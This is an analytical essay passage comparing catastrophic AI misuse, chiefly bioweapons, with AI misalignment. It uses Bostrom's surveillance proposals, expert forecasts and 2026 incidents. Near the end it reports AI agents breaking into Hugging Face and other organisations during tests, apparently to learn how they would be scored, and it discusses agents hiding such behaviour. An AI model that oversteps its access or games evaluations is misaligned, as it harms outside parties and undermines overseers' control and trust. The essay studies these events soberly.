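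The formula for at least one success implies that halving the number of willing people roughly halves a small risk. Bostrom's estimate differs because he is thinking of a weapon so easy to use that nearly everyone who tries will succeed. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if it takes them from above the number needed to devastate civilisation to below it. That number depends on how many people each attacker can kill, and Bostrom considers one million, ten million and so on up to everyone alive roughly equally likely. The range from one million to eight billion spans about 3.9 factors of ten. A halving covers 0.3 of a factor of ten, or about 8 per cent of the range, which fits his estimate.

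Bostrom's remaining options are much stronger policing and global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the system cost 140 dollars per person a year, it could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of global economic output. It might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

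The loss of liberty would be much harder to bear. Bostrom acknowledges that people who know everything they do is recorded may become bland and timid, and that those with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives would have nowhere to hide. Even if the system wrongly flagged each person only once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a day among eight billion people. Bostrom also suggests that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

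A government could also turn the system against its opponents. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism", because a ruler would only have to switch on what his predecessors had built. Amodei, who shares Bostrom's fear of lone attackers, considers mass surveillance of a country's own citizens entirely illegitimate, even in a democracy. He fears that AI could read billions of conversations, identify everyone who disagrees with the government and suppress opposition before it grows. He wants new laws against this, possibly including an amendment to the American constitution.

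Bostrom suggests that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use of the system and could hide any information an official did not need. He also suggests that a government could build it in advance but leave most of it switched off. He thinks waiting until the danger is obvious would be risky, because the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. A system built calmly might also be less oppressive than one built in a panic. These safeguards might help, but the people who would have to respect them have the most to gain from removing them.

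Even a small risk that surveillance will be abused could outweigh its benefit. In the earlier example, 80 willing people have about a 21 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in thirty years. If surveillance removed that danger completely but had a 1 per cent chance each year of being taken over by a tyrant, the chance of tyranny over the same period would be about 26 per cent. Comparing the two outcomes is a matter of judgement. A plague that killed a billion people might be worse than a dictatorship that lasted ten years, but a worldwide dictatorship with perfect surveillance might never end. These numbers are invented, and the case for surveillance would be much stronger if the risk of attack were ten times higher.

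Global governance has similar attractions and dangers. If one release could kill billions, a single country that failed to police its citizens would endanger all the others, so Bostrom thinks some institution would need the power to force it to do so. He allows that one dominant superpower could do this as well as a world government could. He calls either one a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold there, no rival would exist to show a better way. Global governance would also be very hard to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union knew for decades that their nuclear weapons might destroy them both, yet they managed only limited disarmament. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but sees some chance of it on biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have them.

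Bostrom does not say whether his remedies would be worthwhile overall, and he suggests starting with narrower ones in practice. These include tracking important equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, making suppliers verify their customers, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA so that fewer people own machines that make it. The new American policy already includes some of these measures.

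For biological weapons, the narrower measures are much better as long as attackers depend on things that relatively few organisations sell. Watching about 700 DNA suppliers is far less intrusive than watching eight billion people, and a supplier that wrongly flagged an order would usually delay an experiment, not put someone in prison. That advantage would disappear if people could make what they needed at home with unrestricted machines. Building screening into the machines would help preserve the advantage, and would be much easier to do before millions of people owned one.

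## What estimates and incidents say about the two dangers

Whether a government should spend its next million on screening DNA orders or on alignment research depends partly on how likely each danger is. Nobody can measure these probabilities, because neither danger has yet caused a catastrophe. Researchers have asked specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate them, and the serious incidents of 2026 are another kind of evidence.

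### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed forecasts of misuse concern biology. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and checks them against events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Over thirty years, a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to about 9 per cent, and one of 1.5 per cent to about 36 per cent.

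The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They put the yearly risk in that world at 1.25 per cent. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers protected their models against users' attempts to trick them and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. No country has yet combined them, and the new American screening policy covers only part of the market.

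Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but SecureBio reported in April 2025 that o3 already had. TIME concluded that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier, but warned that forecasts of very rare events are unreliable.

That conclusion assumes that the experts correctly predicted how they would change their minds. Later in 2025 the Institute surveyed 77 other people for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. SecureBio had published its result by then, but their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. They may have given the exam score less weight than the first group had, or they may not have heard about it. The Institute has said it will question the original experts again, which would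 help to explain the difference.

The forecasters also disagreed widely. The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. When 65 of the forecasters learned that AI had not significantly helped the novices, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute counts accidental releases as human-caused, so some of this small risk does not come from malicious people. If a 0.3 per cent yearly risk came entirely from 80 willing attackers, each would have about a one in 27,000 chance of success a year.

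### Older estimates from Ord and a forecasting tournament

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in ten from unaligned AI. These are one person's judgements, made before AI chatbots became popular, and the pandemic figure covers states and accidents as well as lone attackers.

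The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median biological risk expert gave a 1 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01 per cent. Only seven of these experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk, so the higher figure may not represent the field. The superforecasters had proved themselves mostly on questions about the near future, which doesn't guarantee that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

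Experts and superforecasters agreed that pathogens were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was about 3 per cent, roughly three times their estimate for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 per cent, more than thirty times their estimate for engineered pathogens.

The biological forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected the two questions. They may also have been thinking of causes other than an attack by people, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. That would be misalignment, so a forecast about pathogens can include some of the misalignment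 risk that people want to compare it with.

The superforecasters also thought attacks killing more than 100,000 people were unlikely. Their median forecasts for the number of such attacks by 2050 were 0.15 by states and 0.038 by private individuals and groups. On these figures, private attackers account for only about a fifth of the roughly 0.19 expected attacks. But the tournament took place before most people had used a capable chatbot, and cheap expert help should raise the risk of private attacks more than the risk of state attacks.

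### What AI researchers say

In 2023, AI Impacts asked published AI researchers how much concern various possibilities deserved, including AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. DailyAI reports that over 70 per cent of respondents were concerned about engineered weapons, compared with 86 per cent for deepfakes. Deepfakes are far less deadly than a plague, so respondents were evidently not ranking dangers by how many people they could kill.

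Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the edition of the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026. In December 2024, 1,580 researchers answered it. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year before. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

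This 10 per cent includes misuse as well as misalignment, since a terrorist with an obedient AI could cause extinction and a dictator with one could permanently disempower everyone else. A smaller poll, conducted by Cybernews in October 2026, came closer to addressing the cause. Most of the 103 researchers it covered thought the main risks came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But effects on society can include unemployment, and 103 people are too few to represent the profession.

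### One scale for both dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 specialists judge misuse and misalignment by the same standard. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The specialists estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

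If governments and companies took no new measures, the average probability was 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 per cent for misaligned AI. With practical, affordable measures, the figures fell to 12 and 9 per cent. The probability for misuse is slightly higher in both cases, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 21 per cent figure runs from about 15 to 27.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

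The comparison is also indirect, partly because the weapons category covers everything from a government's autonomous weapons to a lone attacker with a chatbot. A separate category for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, includes harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so different people judged misuse and misalignment, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

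### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table sets out what each of the main estimates actually measures.

| Source | Cause | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | About a century | 3.3% |
| Ord | Unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe | About a century | 10% |
| Williams, experts | Engineered pathogens | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% |
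| Williams, superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.01% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | People, with highly capable AI | Over 100,000 deaths in an epidemic | One year | 1.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Weapons and cyberattacks | A million deaths, 100 billion dollars or similar | Five years | 21% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Misaligned AI | A million deaths, 100 billion dollars or similar | Five years | 17% |
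| Portfolio | Any AI | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No fixed date | 10% |

Differences in time span are the easiest to correct. A yearly risk of 1.5 per cent comes to about 7 per cent over five years, a third of the 21 per cent estimated for weapons and cyberattacks. The 21 per cent estimate requires ten times as many deaths, which should make it lower, but it also includes many acts of war and cyberattacks that cost 100 billion dollars and kill nobody. The share that comes from individuals seeking mass death can't be calculated from these figures.

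Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while most of the other surveys report medians. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the same answers gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Comparing the mean for one danger with the median for the other could reverse which ranks higher.

Several of these estimates also don't give the chance of misuse in a world that has avoided a misalignment catastrophe, which the combined-risk formula requires. Someone who expects misaligned AI to arrive first might report a low chance of misuse only because there would be little time for it.

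A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, questioned the institute's standing panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and 2 per cent if it progressed slowly. These estimates are hard to assign to a particular cause, because the question covered AI-caused catastrophes in general. Some respondents also argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

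The panel also considered much smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. Its members most often expected these to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate weaponisation lower. They may still have thought misuse important, since many cyberattacks are misuse, and the most likely cause of 50 deaths may be very unlikely to cause a million.

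### Break-ins by AI agents and attacks by people

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The researchers running the test did not know about the break-in, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg analysis. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test would be scored. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

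Nobody asked for these break-ins, so they count as misalignment, although human carelessness helped make them possible. They are strong evidence that current agents, including many working together, can pursue a task in ways their developers do not want. The break-ins are much weaker evidence that an AI would try to kill or rule people, because finding out how a test is scored is a narrow aim and nobody is reported to have died.

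People have died in plots where the attackers used chatbots, but the weapons were ordinary explosives, and the attackers might well have managed without AI. No AI-assisted CBRN attack with mass casualties appears on the public record. Transformer wrote in early 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened yet, and none appears to have been reported since.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* says that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases are closer to the feared kind of misuse than the bomb plots are, but they do not establish that anyone wanted a weapon, or that Claude's answers would have helped make one. People may hide their location because Claude is unavailable in their country, and researchers sometimes modify pathogens for legitimate reasons.

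Incident counts cannot show which danger is greater. Neither record contains a catastrophe, so the calculation based on years without one gives the same very high upper limit for both. The counts also depend on who is in a position to detect incidents. A developer can search its own test records for misbehaviour, while a plotter may run a model at home and delete all the records. Misaligned behaviour can also go unnoticed, particularly if an agent hides it.

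Agents that can break into a real company's systems without being told to could presumably also do so on the instructions of a criminal who had removed their safeguards. Anyone who became more worried about misaligned AI because of the Hugging Face break-ins therefore has some reason to worry more about misuse too.

### What could change the balance

A few more years without an attack would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent and one of 1.5 per cent are equally likely. The chance of ten years without an attack is 97 per cent at the lower risk and 86 per cent at the higher one. After ten such years, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

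He could learn more, and sooner, from laboratory trials. After seeing Hong and colleagues' result, forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They said a success rate of 50 per cent would raise their estimate of the yearly outbreak risk to 1.3 per cent. A rate near 50 per cent would strengthen the case for putting misuse first. A foiled plot would also strengthen it if someone without training had got further than Aum's biologists and chat records showed that AI had supplied the missing skill. The sceptics' case would be stronger if repeated trials of capable agents found little benefit, or if records showed that determined users kept getting stuck at the same practical step.

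The most useful evidence about misalignment will come after developers fix their tests. If the break-ins happened mainly because test systems were badly isolated, they should become rare even as agents improve. The case for putting misalignment first will be much stronger if agents keep exceeding their instructions in well-run tests and ordinary work, or begin to hide that they do. That case would weaken if very capable agents reliably did what they were told for a long time, but a malicious person could then rely on them too.

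The first major disaster caused by AI may provide further evidence, because investigators might be able to establish whether a person ordered the harm or an agent caused it unasked. The Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of at least one event with 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that, if it happened, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2031. A single disaster of that size would still be a poor guide to what could kill millions.
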